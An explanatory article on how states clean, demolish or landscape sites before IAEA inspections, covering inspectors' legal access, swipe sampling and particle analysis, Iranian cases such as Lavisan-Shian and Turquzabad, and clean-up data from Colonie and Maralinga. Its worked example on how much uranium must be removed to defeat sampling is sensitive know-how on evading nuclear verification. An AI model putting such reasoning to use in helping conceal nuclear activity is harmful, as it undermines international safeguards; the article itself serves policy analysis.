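# Site sanitization and the limits of erasing nuclear traces before inspection

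## How inspectors look for nuclear traces, and what sanitization means

Site sanitization is the demolition, cleaning, refitting or landscaping of a place so that inspectors find less when they arrive. The term is used mostly in nuclear inspection, especially by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The dispute is usually over whether a state demolished a building to hide something or for another reason.

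Clearing a site does not always prevent inspectors from finding uranium there, as several of the best-known cases, from Iran, show. From 2019, the IAEA questioned Iran about four locations that Iran had never declared to it. Inspectors sampled Turquzabad in 2019 and Varamin and Marivan in 2020, and found particles of processed uranium at all three, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Yet most of the buildings at Varamin had been demolished in 2004, and satellite images showed scraping and landscaping at Turquzabad from November 2018, three months before the inspectors arrived. Inspectors did not visit the fourth location, Lavisan-Shian, because the agency judged that a visit would have no "verification value" after the "extensive sanitization and levelling" there.

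Iran rejects what the IAEA infers from the particles. It told the agency in 2023 that there had been no nuclear activity or storage at Varamin or Turquzabad. Iran wrote in reply to a later IAEA report that its security authorities had found clues that sabotage or a malicious act had contributed to the contamination.

### What the IAEA may ask for

Inspectors' powers depend on which agreements a state has accepted. Iran ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and concluded a comprehensive safeguards agreement in 1974. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) says such an agreement requires a government to declare its entire inventory of certain nuclear materials and related facilities. The IAEA tests that declaration through safeguards, which consist of inspections, measurements and record checks.

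The model text for these agreements, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), limits routine inspectors to reading the accounting records and visiting "strategic points", which the agency and the state have fixed beforehand for each declared facility. The state normally gets a day's notice for the most sensitive plants and stores and a week's for the rest, though the agency may make some visits unannounced. These rules are well suited to checking whether declared material is still where the state said it was, but poorly suited to finding out whether there is material the state never mentioned. To look for such material, the IAEA may seek a special inspection when it finds a state's information inadequate, but it must first consult the state, and any extra access comes "in agreement with the State". If they cannot agree,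 the matter can go to the IAEA's 35-nation governing body, the Board of Governors, which may call for action it considers "essential and urgent", words it applied to Iran in November 2022.

The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text dates from 1997, gives the IAEA more information and wider access. Inspectors may go anywhere on a declared nuclear site and to facilities the state has decommissioned. They may also take environmental samples at any other location the agency names. These are samples of dust, soil, vegetation or water, which a laboratory tests for traces of nuclear material. Inspectors must give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site for another purpose.

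These rights have limits, most of which slow inspectors down. The IAEA must give written reasons for requesting access, and it must let the state explain itself first unless delay would defeat the purpose. At a location the state has not declared, inspectors may only take samples at first. They may look around or use radiation detectors only if the results do not resolve the question. A state that is "unable to provide such access" must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at adjacent locations or by other means.

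At the end of 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states. Iran signed it in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006 and provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021. The IAEA visited Lavisan-Shian in 2004 and sampled the other three places in 2019 and 2020, all while Iran was applying the protocol.

Even where inspectors have a right to enter, the state may ask for managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to what is being checked. The protocol allows it for three purposes: to stop the spread of information useful to weapon-makers, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect commercial secrets. The limits must not stop the agency from doing the checks needed for credible assurance that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activity. For example,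 Iran gave the IAEA managed access to its Gchine uranium mine in 2014.

A military site is harder for inspectors to enter than a declared nuclear plant, chiefly because routine inspections don't cover it. Safeguards law defines a "facility" as a reactor, an enrichment plant or another installation on a short list, or a location that customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material. (The unit weights material by enrichment, so one effective kilogram is ten tonnes of natural uranium but only 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%.) A munitions works is none of these. Tariq Rauf made this point about Parchin, a large Iranian military-industrial complex, in *Environmental Sampling in Iran*, written in 2015 after he had left a senior verification post at the IAEA. The IAEA had no agreed strategic points or regular visits there, so it had to name a spot, justify its interest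 and negotiate access.

Rauf thought managed access under the Additional Protocol was the way to get inspectors into Parchin. But Iran was not applying the protocol when the IAEA first asked to see a particular location there, in February 2012. The visit took place in September 2015, under an arrangement the two sides had negotiated separately.

### From the wall to the laboratory

Inspectors usually take environmental samples with a swipe, a small clean cloth they rub over a surface to pick up dust. Much of the procedure is meant to keep stray uranium off the cloth. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), technicians assemble the sampling kits in a clean room, and at least two people do the sampling. A collector handles the cloth while an assistant keeps away from it. Before they enter, the assistant swipes the team's hands and clothing so that analysts can later check whether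 the inspectors carried uranium in with them. According to Rauf, inspectors have in a few cases brought in traces from an earlier inspection in another country.

In Rauf's account of the procedure, each kit holds six sterile swipes in a sterile bag. The collector wipes walls, doors, floors, cracks, machinery and drains, then puts all six swipes back in the bag. The team fills three, four or more bags at each location. Inspectors seal the bags on the spot and take them to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Staff there open the bags in a sterile environment, re-bag the swipes and label them only with numbers, so the analysts don't know where they came from. One set stays at Seibersdorf, and two or three more go to outside laboratories, which the IAEA picks at random from a network that had 18 members in nine countries in 2015. The laboratories' results must match before they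 count as a finding, positive or negative.

The seals and the chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each bag, guard against tampering in transit. The numbers guard against bias from an analyst who expects a certain answer, and the parallel laboratories guard against one laboratory's mistake. None of these measures helps if the inspector did not wipe a surface that held traces.

At Seibersdorf, analysts first screen each sample for radioactivity and for elements such as uranium and plutonium. They can then analyse it in either of two ways. In bulk analysis, they dissolve the whole swipe and measure how much uranium or plutonium it held and the average mix of isotopes (atoms of one element that differ in weight). In particle analysis, they pick out single grains about a thousandth of a millimetre across and study the size, shape, elements and isotopes of each.

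The second route matters because an average over the whole swipe can hide a small amount of enriched uranium. Suppose a swipe carries 1,000 nanograms of natural uranium from ordinary soil, with 0.711% of that uranium being the isotope uranium-235, and one nanogram of uranium enriched to 4%. The average for the swipe is about 0.714%, which is easy to miss. An analyst who measures individual particles may find one at 4%, a level that does not occur naturally in soil.

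### Uranium that people have processed, and work without uranium

Rock and soil contain uranium almost everywhere, so finding it on a cloth means little. Inspectors look for anthropogenic uranium, whose chemical form or isotopes show that people processed it. Some particles have natural isotopes but are compounds of the kind that conversion plants make when they turn ore into feed for enrichment. In others, the isotopes have changed. A share of uranium-235 well above the natural 0.7% points to enrichment, and a share below it points to the depleted material that enrichment leaves behind. Uranium-236, which hardly occurs in nature, forms when uranium spends time in a reactor. The dust at Turquzabad contained some particles altered only in their chemistry and others with altered isotopes.

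A result like that shows that processed uranium was present at a location, but not who brought it there or why. Iran can therefore suggest sabotage, and the IAEA can keep asking for a better explanation.

The IAEA connects the suspected sites with the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons programme. According to information in the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), the work began in the late 1980s at the Physics Research Centre, came together in the Amad Plan under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in the early 2000s, and stopped in late 2003. The same information indicates that those involved fully documented the work, then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces so that little would remain to identify it. Iran denied that any such programme had existed. The IAEA concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable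 for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive, and that later activities were not a coordinated effort. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) reports that, ten years after that assessment, the agency placed Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin in one "undeclared structured nuclear programme". The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) describes Turquzabad as the site where nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from that programme was stored between 2009 and 2018.

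Much of the work that worried the IAEA needed no uranium. Its 2015 assessment covers chemical trials that used substitute materials, in one case expressly to avoid uncontrolled contamination, and mock-ups of bomb components made from dense materials other than uranium. In hydrodynamic tests, engineers compress these mock-ups with explosives and record whether the shock closes in evenly from all sides. The IAEA also concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though it called the calculations incomplete and fragmented.

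A room used only for work of this kind contains no uranium to find, whether or not anyone has cleaned it. Analysts can test for other residues, such as those of explosives, but ordinary arms production leaves those too. The hardware is ambiguous too. The IAEA judged that Iran's fast-acting detonators had features relevant to a nuclear device, but acknowledged that civilian and conventional military users increasingly buy detonators of that type.

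### What people do to a site

Sanitization covers several kinds of work that destroy different evidence. Removing equipment takes away objects that an inspector would recognise but leaves the dust on the walls. At Parchin, the IAEA was interested in a large cylinder that it suspected was a chamber for explosives tests, but its Director General saw no chamber when he walked through the building in September 2015. He did see signs of recent refurbishment. Cleaning or refitting a room affects the surfaces that inspectors swipe for samples. Demolition removes those surfaces altogether, along with the layout of the rooms, which might have hinted at their use. Scraping off soil and carting it away removes some of the dust and waste that settled outside.

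The IAEA does not use the word "sanitization" consistently. Its February 2025 report uses it for Lavisan-Shian, but refers to "significant changes" at Varamin and "scraping and landscaping" at Turquzabad. The latter two terms describe what happened without suggesting why.

Such work can have many innocent reasons. Tenants move out, roofs leak, and a workshop that handled toxic or explosive substances needs a thorough cleaning before anyone else can use it. The Additional Protocol defines a "decommissioned" facility as one whose essential structures and equipment have been removed or no longer work, so that nobody can use it for nuclear material. From outside, such a plant may look much like a sanitized one, but the state has declared it, and inspectors may enter and take swipe samples to confirm the declaration. When a site is undeclared, outsiders have to judge the purpose of the work largely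 by its timing.

The building work at Parchin came after the IAEA had asked for access, and that timing is hard to explain by routine maintenance alone. But the agency's 2015 conclusion addressed the effect of Iran's activities rather than their motive. It found that they had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

### Timeline, 2003 to 2026

Inspectors can no longer take samples at places like these. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that all access under the Additional Protocol ended in February 2021. The wars of 2025 and 2026 also closed most of Iran's declared facilities to inspectors. In November 2026, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*). Days later, four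 Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2003 | Work under the Amad Plan stops, according to information given to the IAEA. |
| 2003–2004 | Lavisan-Shian undergoes sanitization and levelling; the IAEA gains access in 2004. Most buildings at Varamin come down in 2004. |
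| December 2003 – February 2006 | Iran applies the Additional Protocol voluntarily. |
| February 2012 | The IAEA first asks to visit a particular location at Parchin. Extensive building and earth works follow. |
| September 2015 | The IAEA's Director General visits Parchin, and sampling there ends. |
| January 2016 – February 2021 | Iran applies the Additional Protocol provisionally. |
| November 2018 | Scraping and landscaping begin at Turquzabad. |
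| 2019–2020 | Inspectors find anthropogenic uranium at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. |
| January 2022 | The IAEA tells Iran that it no longer regards the Lavisan-Shian question as outstanding, but keeps its view that undeclared uranium work took place there. |
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's Board finds Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel and then the United States attack Iranian nuclear facilities. The IAEA withdraws its inspectors. |
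| September – November 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on steps to resume inspections; Iran ends the agreement on 20 November. |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel begin further attacks on Iran. |
| 19 November 2026 | The United States, Britain, France and Germany press Iran to let inspectors return to the bombed sites. In the preceding quarter they had inspected only the Bushehr power plant (Murphy). |

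## How well uranium particles survive cleaning

Specialists have disagreed about how much uranium cleaners are likely to miss in a building before inspectors arrive. In August 2015 Rauf wrote that there was "no way" a state could be confident of erasing all signs of nuclear material from a place where it had used some. He cited the sensitivity of laboratories, which can detect about a nanogram (a billionth of a gram) of nuclear material using electron microscopes and mass spectrometers, which sort atoms by weight.

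Albright and Avagyan (2012), of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, argued in *Activity at Parchin Explosive Testing Site Continues* that extensive demolition and cleanup can prevent the IAEA from detecting hidden activities, even with environmental sampling. They wrote that Iran had cleaned sites before, and that inspectors had determined what happened there in some cases but not others. At Parchin, satellite images from spring 2012 showed that two buildings were gone and that earth-moving had changed the ground around them.

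Albright and Avagyan also doubted that every kind of test would leave a usable trace. Some people had suggested that if Iran had tested a neutron source for a bomb in the suspected steel chamber, the neutrons would have made the steel slightly radioactive. Albright and Avagyan replied that such a test releases few neutrons and that much of the resulting radioactivity fades quickly. Iran could also say that it had bought the steel already contaminated, or it could have removed the chamber. Even so, they thought it difficult to predict how the IAEA would fare if it got in.

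Both positions can be true, since Rauf's claim is about how confident a state can be that cleaning worked and the Institute's is about whether it can work at all. A state might clean a building, remain unsure of the result, and still have removed everything the inspectors would have found. The two sides differ on how often they expect that to happen, which depends on how many particles the work produced, what fraction survived the cleaning, and how many of the remaining particles the swipes pick up. Neither side gave figures for these.

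### How uranium becomes dust, and where it settles

Uranium metal can catch fire when it is finely divided, as workshop chips and turnings often are. A factory at Colonie, New York, therefore burned its scrap in a furnace to turn it into oxide. The furnace also sent oxide particles up the stack, and researchers later recovered grains 0.5 to 150 micrometres across from nearby soil and dust (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). Many were spheres, often hollow, which Lloyd, Mosselmans and colleagues (2009), in *The morphologies and compositions of depleted uranium particles from an environmental case-study*, attributed to molten droplets that had oxidised. Depleted-uranium shells produce similar particles when they hit armour.

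Explosives scatter material more violently. At Maralinga, in South Australia, British scientists blew up devices containing plutonium and uranium between 1960 and 1963 to see what an accident might do. According to *Maralinga*, a technical account of the site and its clean-up, jets of burning plutonium rose hundreds of feet, and the wind deposited the material in long plumes. It landed as visible fragments of metal and plastic, as particles under a millimetre across that look like ordinary soil, and as dust fine enough to inhale.

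Coarse grains fall close to their source, while fine ones can travel a long way. *The distribution of depleted uranium contamination in Colonie, NY, USA* (Lloyd, Chenery and Parrish, 2009) reports that about half of the uranium that settled within 600 metres of the Colonie factory landed in the first 200 metres. But in May 1979, depleted-uranium particles about a micrometre wide were found 16 and 41 kilometres away, during a routine check of air filters that was not meant to detect the factory's emissions.

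### How little a laboratory needs

A sphere of uranium dioxide one micrometre across holds about 5 picograms of uranium (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram). The IAEA's analysts study single grains of about this size, which hold roughly 1/200 of Rauf's nanogram. When Lloyd and colleagues separated uranium from dissolved soil in a clean room, the process typically added less than a tenth of a picogram, so stray uranium from the laboratory need not mask such a small signal.

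Analysts who dissolve a whole sample need far more uranium to detect it. For most of their soil measurements, Lloyd and colleagues used a cheaper instrument and skipped the separation step. They could detect 0.05 micrograms of depleted uranium in a gram of soil that also held one microgram of natural uranium. In the 60-gram portions they used, the smallest detectable amount was about 3 micrograms, equivalent to one grain 84 micrometres across. That is some 600,000 times as much uranium as the one-micrometre sphere holds, so a detection limit means little unless the method is given.

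The uranium at Colonie was also easier to detect than the uranium inspectors look for may be, because even a little depleted uranium shifts the average isotope ratio of a soil sample. At Parchin, the Institute suspected that Iran had used natural uranium metal as a stand-in for weapon material. Natural uranium would not shift the ratio, and uranium concentrations in Colonie soils already varied from 0.7 to 2.1 micrograms per gram, so an extra 0.05 micrograms per gram would be indistinguishable from that variation. Analysts would have to find individual grains and recognise them by their chemistry or shape.

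### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, except for the mass of a grain. Suppose work in a room releases one milligram of uranium, all of it as dioxide spheres one micrometre across, which makes about 200 million grains. Suppose also that the inspectors' swipes pick up 0.03% of the grains left after cleaning. If each grain reaches the cloth independently, the chance of collecting at least one is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the number expected on the swipes.

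| Fraction surviving the cleaning | Grains left in the room | Grains expected on the swipes | Chance of collecting at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1 in a million | 200 | 0.06 | 6% |

On these assumptions, removing 99.99% of the uranium does almost nothing to prevent its discovery, while removing 99.9999% probably prevents it. This supports Rauf's point about confidence, because a state cannot easily tell which row of the table describes its site. If its own technicians swipe the room and find nothing, they may have missed the same few hundred grains that the inspectors would miss.

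The result is also sensitive to the amount of uranium released and the size of the grains, which inspectors seldom know. If the work released a gram instead of a milligram, 60 grains would reach the swipes even if only one in a million survived. Larger grains make detection less likely. A sphere ten micrometres across holds a thousand times as much uranium as a one-micrometre sphere, so a milligram makes only 200,000 of them. If one in 10,000 survives, the chance of collecting any is 0.6%, compared with 99.8% for one-micrometre spheres.

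Real grains don't behave independently either, because they clump and gather in corners and joints. For the same average number of grains on the swipes, clumping makes a team more likely to collect none, unless the team knows where to wipe. An analyst still has to pick out any collected grain from the other dust before it counts as a finding.

### Colonie: soil that changed and dust that stayed

The example does not show how much uranium survives cleaning. Some of the most detailed public measurements come from places that governments cleaned openly to protect people's health.

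National Lead Industries ran the Colonie factory from 1958 to 1984, making armour-piercing projectiles, counterweights and radiation shielding from depleted uranium. In 1973 its permits allowed it to discharge 3.9 kilograms of uranium. Lloyd and colleagues estimated from the amount in the soil that the factory had released at least 139 kilograms a year on average, and about 4.8 tonnes in all. After New York state closed the factory, the US Department of Energy demolished its buildings and removed soil from 53 neighbouring properties. The Army Corps of Engineers finished removing contaminated soil from the factory site in 2007. The whole clean-up reportedly cost $190 million.

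Lloyd and colleagues took their samples in 2006 and 2007, around the last stage of that work. At each place they combined soil from five points in a ten-metre square, keeping the top five centimetres separate from the ten below, then dissolved the soil and measured its isotopes. More than a third of the uranium in surface soil 5.1 kilometres from the factory was depleted. They still detected depleted uranium 5.6 kilometres away in a direction the wind rarely blew.

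The researchers' clearest comparison comes from points within 30 metres of one another, beside the factory. Surface soil there contained 458 micrograms of uranium per gram in 1979 and 500 in 2006, so 27 years of weather had made no visible difference. By 2007, contractors had replaced some of the surface with clean fill, and the concentration had fallen by about 98%, to 7.9 micrograms per gram. That is still well above the natural level of about one microgram per gram, and the excess is more than a hundred times their method's detection limit.

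Indoors, the uranium lasted in places that the clean-up had not touched. The University at Albany's *Study* (2007), a press release, reported that household dust exceeded the federal standard for the site two months after the clean-up ended. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Colonie FUSRAP Site Soils and Dust Record of Decision* (2017) described dust sampled from 12 nearby homes and businesses in 2014 and 2015. At each property, the highest concentration was in a little-used space such as an attic, basement or garage. The highest of all was in a garage loft, where the dust held 630 picocuries (a unit of radioactivity) of uranium per gram. The Corps calculated that the entire loft held about 3 grams of uranium, judged that the dust at these properties posed no unacceptable risk, and left it where it was.

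In rooms where people lived, the highest reading was 4.2 picocuries per gram. If most of that uranium was depleted, this amounts to about 10 micrograms per gram of dust, roughly ten times the level in local soil. Residents had presumably cleaned these rooms many times in the 30 years since the factory's emissions, but they weren't trying to remove every trace, and nobody knows how much dust had originally settled there. The houses are therefore good evidence that undisturbed uranium dust persists for decades, but weaker evidence of how much would remain after a determined effort to remove it.

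Uranium traces also persisted in people. In *Depleted uranium contamination by inhalation exposure and its detection* (2008), Parrish, Horstwood and colleagues tested former workers and residents more than 20 years after their exposure. According to the university's release, all of the workers and up to a fifth of the residents had depleted uranium in their urine.

### Why the grains last

The Colonie grains survived partly because they consist mostly of oxides that are among the least soluble forms of uranium. Lloyd, Mosselmans and colleagues found that after more than 25 years in soil and dust, most of the grains they identified had kept the shapes in which they left the furnace, though some had small corrosion pits.

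Not all uranium is so durable. A review, *Nanometer-micrometer sized depleted uranium (DU) particles in the environment*, links the rate of weathering to the uranium's oxidation state and crystal form. More oxidised uranium can dissolve and move with water. *A laboratory preparation procedure for studying bioaccumulation of U* reports that 92.8% of the uranium stayed in the top five centimetres of soil at the US Army's Yuma Proving Ground, where depleted-uranium projectiles had broken up. But where a lot of water ran off, concentrations had dropped significantly 20 metres from the source.

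At Colonie the uranium had gone deeper. In one soil profile, Lloyd and colleagues estimated that 45% of it lay in the top five centimetres and 99% in the top 40. Earthworms could have mixed it downward. In made ground beside the railway, depleted uranium was still present more than a metre down.

*The nature of Pu-bearing particles from the Maralinga nuclear testing site, Australia* (2021) describes six particles that researchers examined with intense X-rays and whose structure they imaged at the nanometre scale. Most contained plutonium and uranium compounds that would normally react quickly, but metal alloys had enclosed and protected them. The plutonium had mostly stayed in place for some 60 years, while the uranium had often oxidised and moved short distances. The researchers expect the particles to release plutonium slowly for a long time. The sample is small, and the alloys came from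 the particular devices that the British blew up, so dust from a workshop that machined uranium might be less durable.

### Maralinga: three clean-ups that failed and one that met its standard

Britain tried three times to clean Maralinga. In the last attempt, in 1967, it buried debris in pits and mixed the most contaminated surface soil with the soil beneath to dilute the plutonium. Australia accepted British assurances about the result and released Britain from further liability. In May 1984, Australian scientists found large numbers of highly contaminated particles and fragments over a wide area (Williams 2013, *Remediation of Contaminated Lands*). Many thousands of fragments within 500 metres of the firing pads were big enough for a visitor to pick up as souvenirs.

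In *Rehabilitation of Former Nuclear Test Sites at Emu and Maralinga (Australia)* (2003), the Maralinga Rehabilitation Technical Advisory Committee, which oversaw the next clean-up, called the British records limited and frequently incorrect and wrote that they grossly underestimated the volume of the burial pits. At Kuli, another of the test areas, pieces of natural and depleted uranium were still visible on the ground some 30 years after the tests. Finding these problems did not require a sensitive laboratory. Britain wasn't hiding the site from inspectors, but the episode shows how inaccurate an official assurance that a site is clean can be.

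Australia's own project, which ended in 2000, removed the surface soil from about 2.3 square kilometres. Contractors buried about 263,000 cubic metres of it under at least five metres of clean fill. The full programme cost A$108.8 million.

Scientists checked the result by measuring americium-241, a radioactive element that forms as one isotope of plutonium decays and is much easier to detect in the field. The rules for cleared land at Taranaki, the worst site, allowed an average of 3 kilobecquerels per square metre over each hectare (a kilobecquerel is a thousand radioactive decays a second). Particles of up to 100 kilobecquerels could stay, including as many as 1,000 per hectare above 20 kilobecquerels. A 20-kilobecquerel particle contains about 0.16 micrograms of americium, some 30,000 times the mass of uranium in a one-micrometre grain. The survey vehicle had only about an even chance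 of detecting a particle that active as it drove over.

Every cleared plot eventually met these criteria, a few after further treatment. Contamination remained outside the cleared area. In 2010 ARPANSA, Australia's radiation regulator, sampled soil where the wind had deposited contamination in plumes. It reported 55 kilobecquerels of americium per square metre one kilometre outside the soil-removal boundary, and 7 kilobecquerels at seven kilometres. The planners had deliberately left the soil in place on about 120 square kilometres of contaminated land, partly because stripping it all would have damaged the environment. Hunters and travellers could use this land, but nobody could live there permanently.

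### Why a health standard allows so much to remain

A person's risk depends on how much radioactive or toxic material they take in over the years. Regulators can therefore average the contamination over large areas and stop cleaning once the average is low enough. At Maralinga they based the cleanup limit on a dose of 5 millisieverts a year for a full-time resident, which they equated with an annual risk of fatal cancer of no more than 1 in 10,000 by age fifty.

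An inspector needs only a few grains whose composition does not fit the state's account. At Colonie, the limit for soil was 35 picocuries of uranium-238 per gram, or about 104 micrograms of uranium per gram. That is about a hundred times the natural level and 2,000 times the amount of depleted uranium that Lloyd and colleagues could detect. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers calculated that a cubic foot of soil at this limit holds about 4 grams of uranium, which is enough to make 800 billion spheres one micrometre across.

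This gap limits how much the two clean-ups can help settle the dispute between Rauf and the Institute. They show that large, well-funded projects can meet their own standard and still leave traces that a laboratory finds easily. They don't show that traces would survive a project whose managers wanted to remove all of them, because the contractors at Colonie and Maralinga stopped when they reached the permitted level. But those contractors could work in the open for years with good maps of the contamination, while people clearing a secret site may have to hurry and may not know where the dust went.

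### Cleaning a surface and removing it

Cleaning a wall or floor is likely to miss grains in cracks, joints and drains, where inspectors deliberately wipe. Removing the surface takes those grains away too. In the worked example, no grains are left on that surface, however many there were at the start.

How much uranium remains then depends on how far it had spread and how much of that area the state removed. At Colonie, contractors dug out soil beside a railway but left the soil under a siding because removing it would have weakened the track. Three spots there exceeded the site's own limit. They also left part of an old pipe that ran from the factory under the railway. The digging did not affect the dust in nearby attics. At Maralinga, the removed material lies in marked trenches, but a state with something to hide would have to put it somewhere inspectors would not think to sample.

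Rauf's claim is therefore strongest for a room that is still standing, where people handled uranium in the open and inspectors can choose what to wipe. It is weaker if the work used little uranium, or if most of the dust stayed inside a vessel that has since disappeared. The Institute's claim is strongest where both the building and the soil around it are gone. Demolition alone can leave particles behind, as it did at Varamin, but inspectors must then work out where the dust might have travelled before they can take a useful sample.

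## The razing of Lavisan-Shian and the samples taken there in 2004

At Lavisan-Shian, in north-east Tehran, Iran removed the buildings and levelled the ground before inspectors arrived. In June 2004 the IAEA took soil and vegetation from what was by then an empty plot. Its laboratories found no nuclear material, and the agency warned that the razing would have made any very hard to find. (The site is not the same as Mojdeh, also called Lavisan 2, where Iran cleared bombed buildings in 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Shows Sanitization Effort at the Attacked Mojdeh Site*.)

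### What stood on the site

Much of the public information about the compound comes from Iran's own account, which the IAEA (2004) summarised that November. The Physics Research Centre opened there in 1989. Iran said the centre was for "nuclear defence", meaning preparation for casualties from nuclear attacks and accidents, and for giving the Ministry of Defence scientific advice. In 1998 the centre stopped this work and became the Biological Study Centre, which did biological research and some radiation protection. A third body, the Applied Physics Institute, arrived in 2002 to draw on universities for the ministry's research and teaching.

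Iran listed eleven activities of the Physics Research Centre but refused to list its equipment, citing security. The centre's purchases were one reason for suspicion. According to *Physics Research Center (PHRC)*, a profile by Iran Watch, which tracks Iranian weapons programmes, the British government said in February 1998 that the centre had procured goods or technology for nuclear weapons programmes as well as doing ordinary business. By 2004 the IAEA was also asking about the centre's attempts to buy items that could help enrich or convert uranium.

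Two whole-body counters, which measure the radioactivity inside a person, also drew attention. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, argued in *Say “Landscape Architect” in Farsi* (2012) that almost any site that needs one should be declared to the IAEA. But a centre that planned for nuclear casualties would have a use for one even if it never handled uranium. Iran Watch's *Lavizan-Shian Technological Research Center* (2004) says that an American company reportedly sold one of the two to a university or hospital in the early 1990s, under a US export licence. The IAEA found Iran's account of the counters plausible.

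The first public allegation about the site came in May 2003, when the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named it as a biological weapons centre. Iran might therefore have had something other than uranium to hide there.

### The demolition

Commercial satellite images show large buildings on the site on 11 August 2003. By 22 March 2004 the buildings were gone and the earth looked scraped. The IAEA placed the razing after November 2003, so most of it probably took no more than four or five months.

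The Institute for Science and International Security found and released the images. Corey Hinderstein of the Institute said that Iran had taken "dramatic steps" that made it difficult to discover what had happened at the site. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, thought Iran was clearly hiding something, but called the evidence that it was nuclear suggestive rather than conclusive (Geospatial World's *Iran satellite images raise nuclear questions* (2004)).

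Kenneth Brill, then the US ambassador to the IAEA, said in June 2004 that Iran had used "the wrecking ball and bulldozer" to sanitize Lavisan-Shian before inspectors came. The United States also accused Iran of removing a substantial amount of topsoil and rubble and replacing it with new soil. But a diplomat close to the IAEA told Reuters, in a story carried by Gulf News, that the inspectors' visit had produced no proof that anyone had removed soil.

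The IAEA's reports do not establish whether soil was trucked away from Lavisan-Shian or spread across the site. In 2004 the agency described the removal of the buildings and the "razing" of the site, and in 2025 it described "sanitization and levelling". Either method can leave bare, even ground, so images taken months apart may not show which was used.

### Iran's explanation

Iran told the IAEA that the Ministry of Defence and the Municipality of Tehran had been in dispute over the site, and that it had razed the buildings in response to a decision ordering the land's return to the city. A foreign ministry spokesman, Hamid Reza Assefi, dismissed the concern as American "psychological war" and remarked sarcastically that Iranian cities were now expected to get a permit from the mayor of New York before redeveloping anything (RFE/RL (2004)).

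Iran also gave the IAEA documents, some before the agency's September report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), and more before the November report. In both reports, the agency wrote that it was still assessing the documents.

By 2012 the land had become a public park, Kowsar Park, which Lewis sarcastically called one of the finest examples of defence conversion he had seen. The park fits Iran's explanation, but it is weak evidence against concealment, because a ministry that wanted to get rid of a compromising site could also have given it to the city. There could have been both a genuine land dispute and a wish to hide something.

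The timing is suspicious, though less so than at Parchin, where the building work followed an IAEA request for access. The buildings at Lavisan-Shian had been gone for at least three months when the IAEA asked to visit. But the opposition group had already named the site. In October 2003 Iran had also promised the agency a full picture of its nuclear activities, and in December it signed the Additional Protocol. An official who wanted to keep inspectors from learning about the compound would have had good reason to act that winter.

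### What the inspectors sampled

The IAEA asked for access "in the interest of transparency" on 22 June 2004, after the site had come up at a meeting of its Board of Governors, and inspectors went there on 28 June. The agency acknowledged that it has limited legal authority to investigate possible weapons work where there is no link to nuclear material, and it described Iran's permission as a confidence-building measure. It therefore could not easily insist on the equipment list.

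The inspectors do not seem to have had trouble getting access to the ground. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's Director General, said on the day of the visit that they had taken environmental samples and "did all we wanted to". He also told Reuters, in remarks published by Dawn, that they would look at relevant equipment elsewhere the next day. This probably explains why the September report dates the visit to 28 June and the November report dates it to 28–30 June.

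Inspectors took soil and vegetation samples at the site. They also sampled both whole-body counters, one formerly at Lavisan-Shian and the other at Esfahan, and a trailer that Iran said had housed one of them at Lavisan-Shian. By November Iran had still not produced the trailer said to have held the other counter. The trailers could have been informative because they were enclosed spaces that had survived the demolition. If staff had carried uranium dust on their clothes, some of it might have stayed on the floor or seats.

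The November report gives a result only for the soil and vegetation samples, which showed no evidence of nuclear material. But the IAEA wrote that detection in soil would be "very difficult in light of the razing of the site". It added that it could not verify what kind of work had taken place there because the buildings were gone.

Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) wrote in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the sanitization was so thorough that "no environmental sampling was possible". That is wrong as written, because both IAEA reports from 2004 record the sampling and one gives the result. The statement would be closer to the truth if it referred to swipes from the buildings' walls and floors, which nobody could take after the demolition.

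Albright and colleagues also wrote that Iran refused to let the IAEA see the rubble it had hauled away. Such a refusal would have mattered because broken floors, walls and drains could still have carried dust from inside the rooms. But neither of the 2004 reports mentions a request for the rubble or a refusal. They do record that Iran withheld the equipment list, and the November report adds that a trailer was missing. In the September report, the agency welcomed Iran's cooperation in giving access to the site. Iran may have refused in discussions that the agency did not report.

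### Why soil was a poor substitute for a room

Inspectors can still find nuclear traces in a refitted building. Iran removed equipment and moved internal walls at Kalaye Electric, a centrifuge workshop in Tehran, but the IAEA detected enriched uranium there anyway, according to Iran Watch's *Kalaye Electric*.

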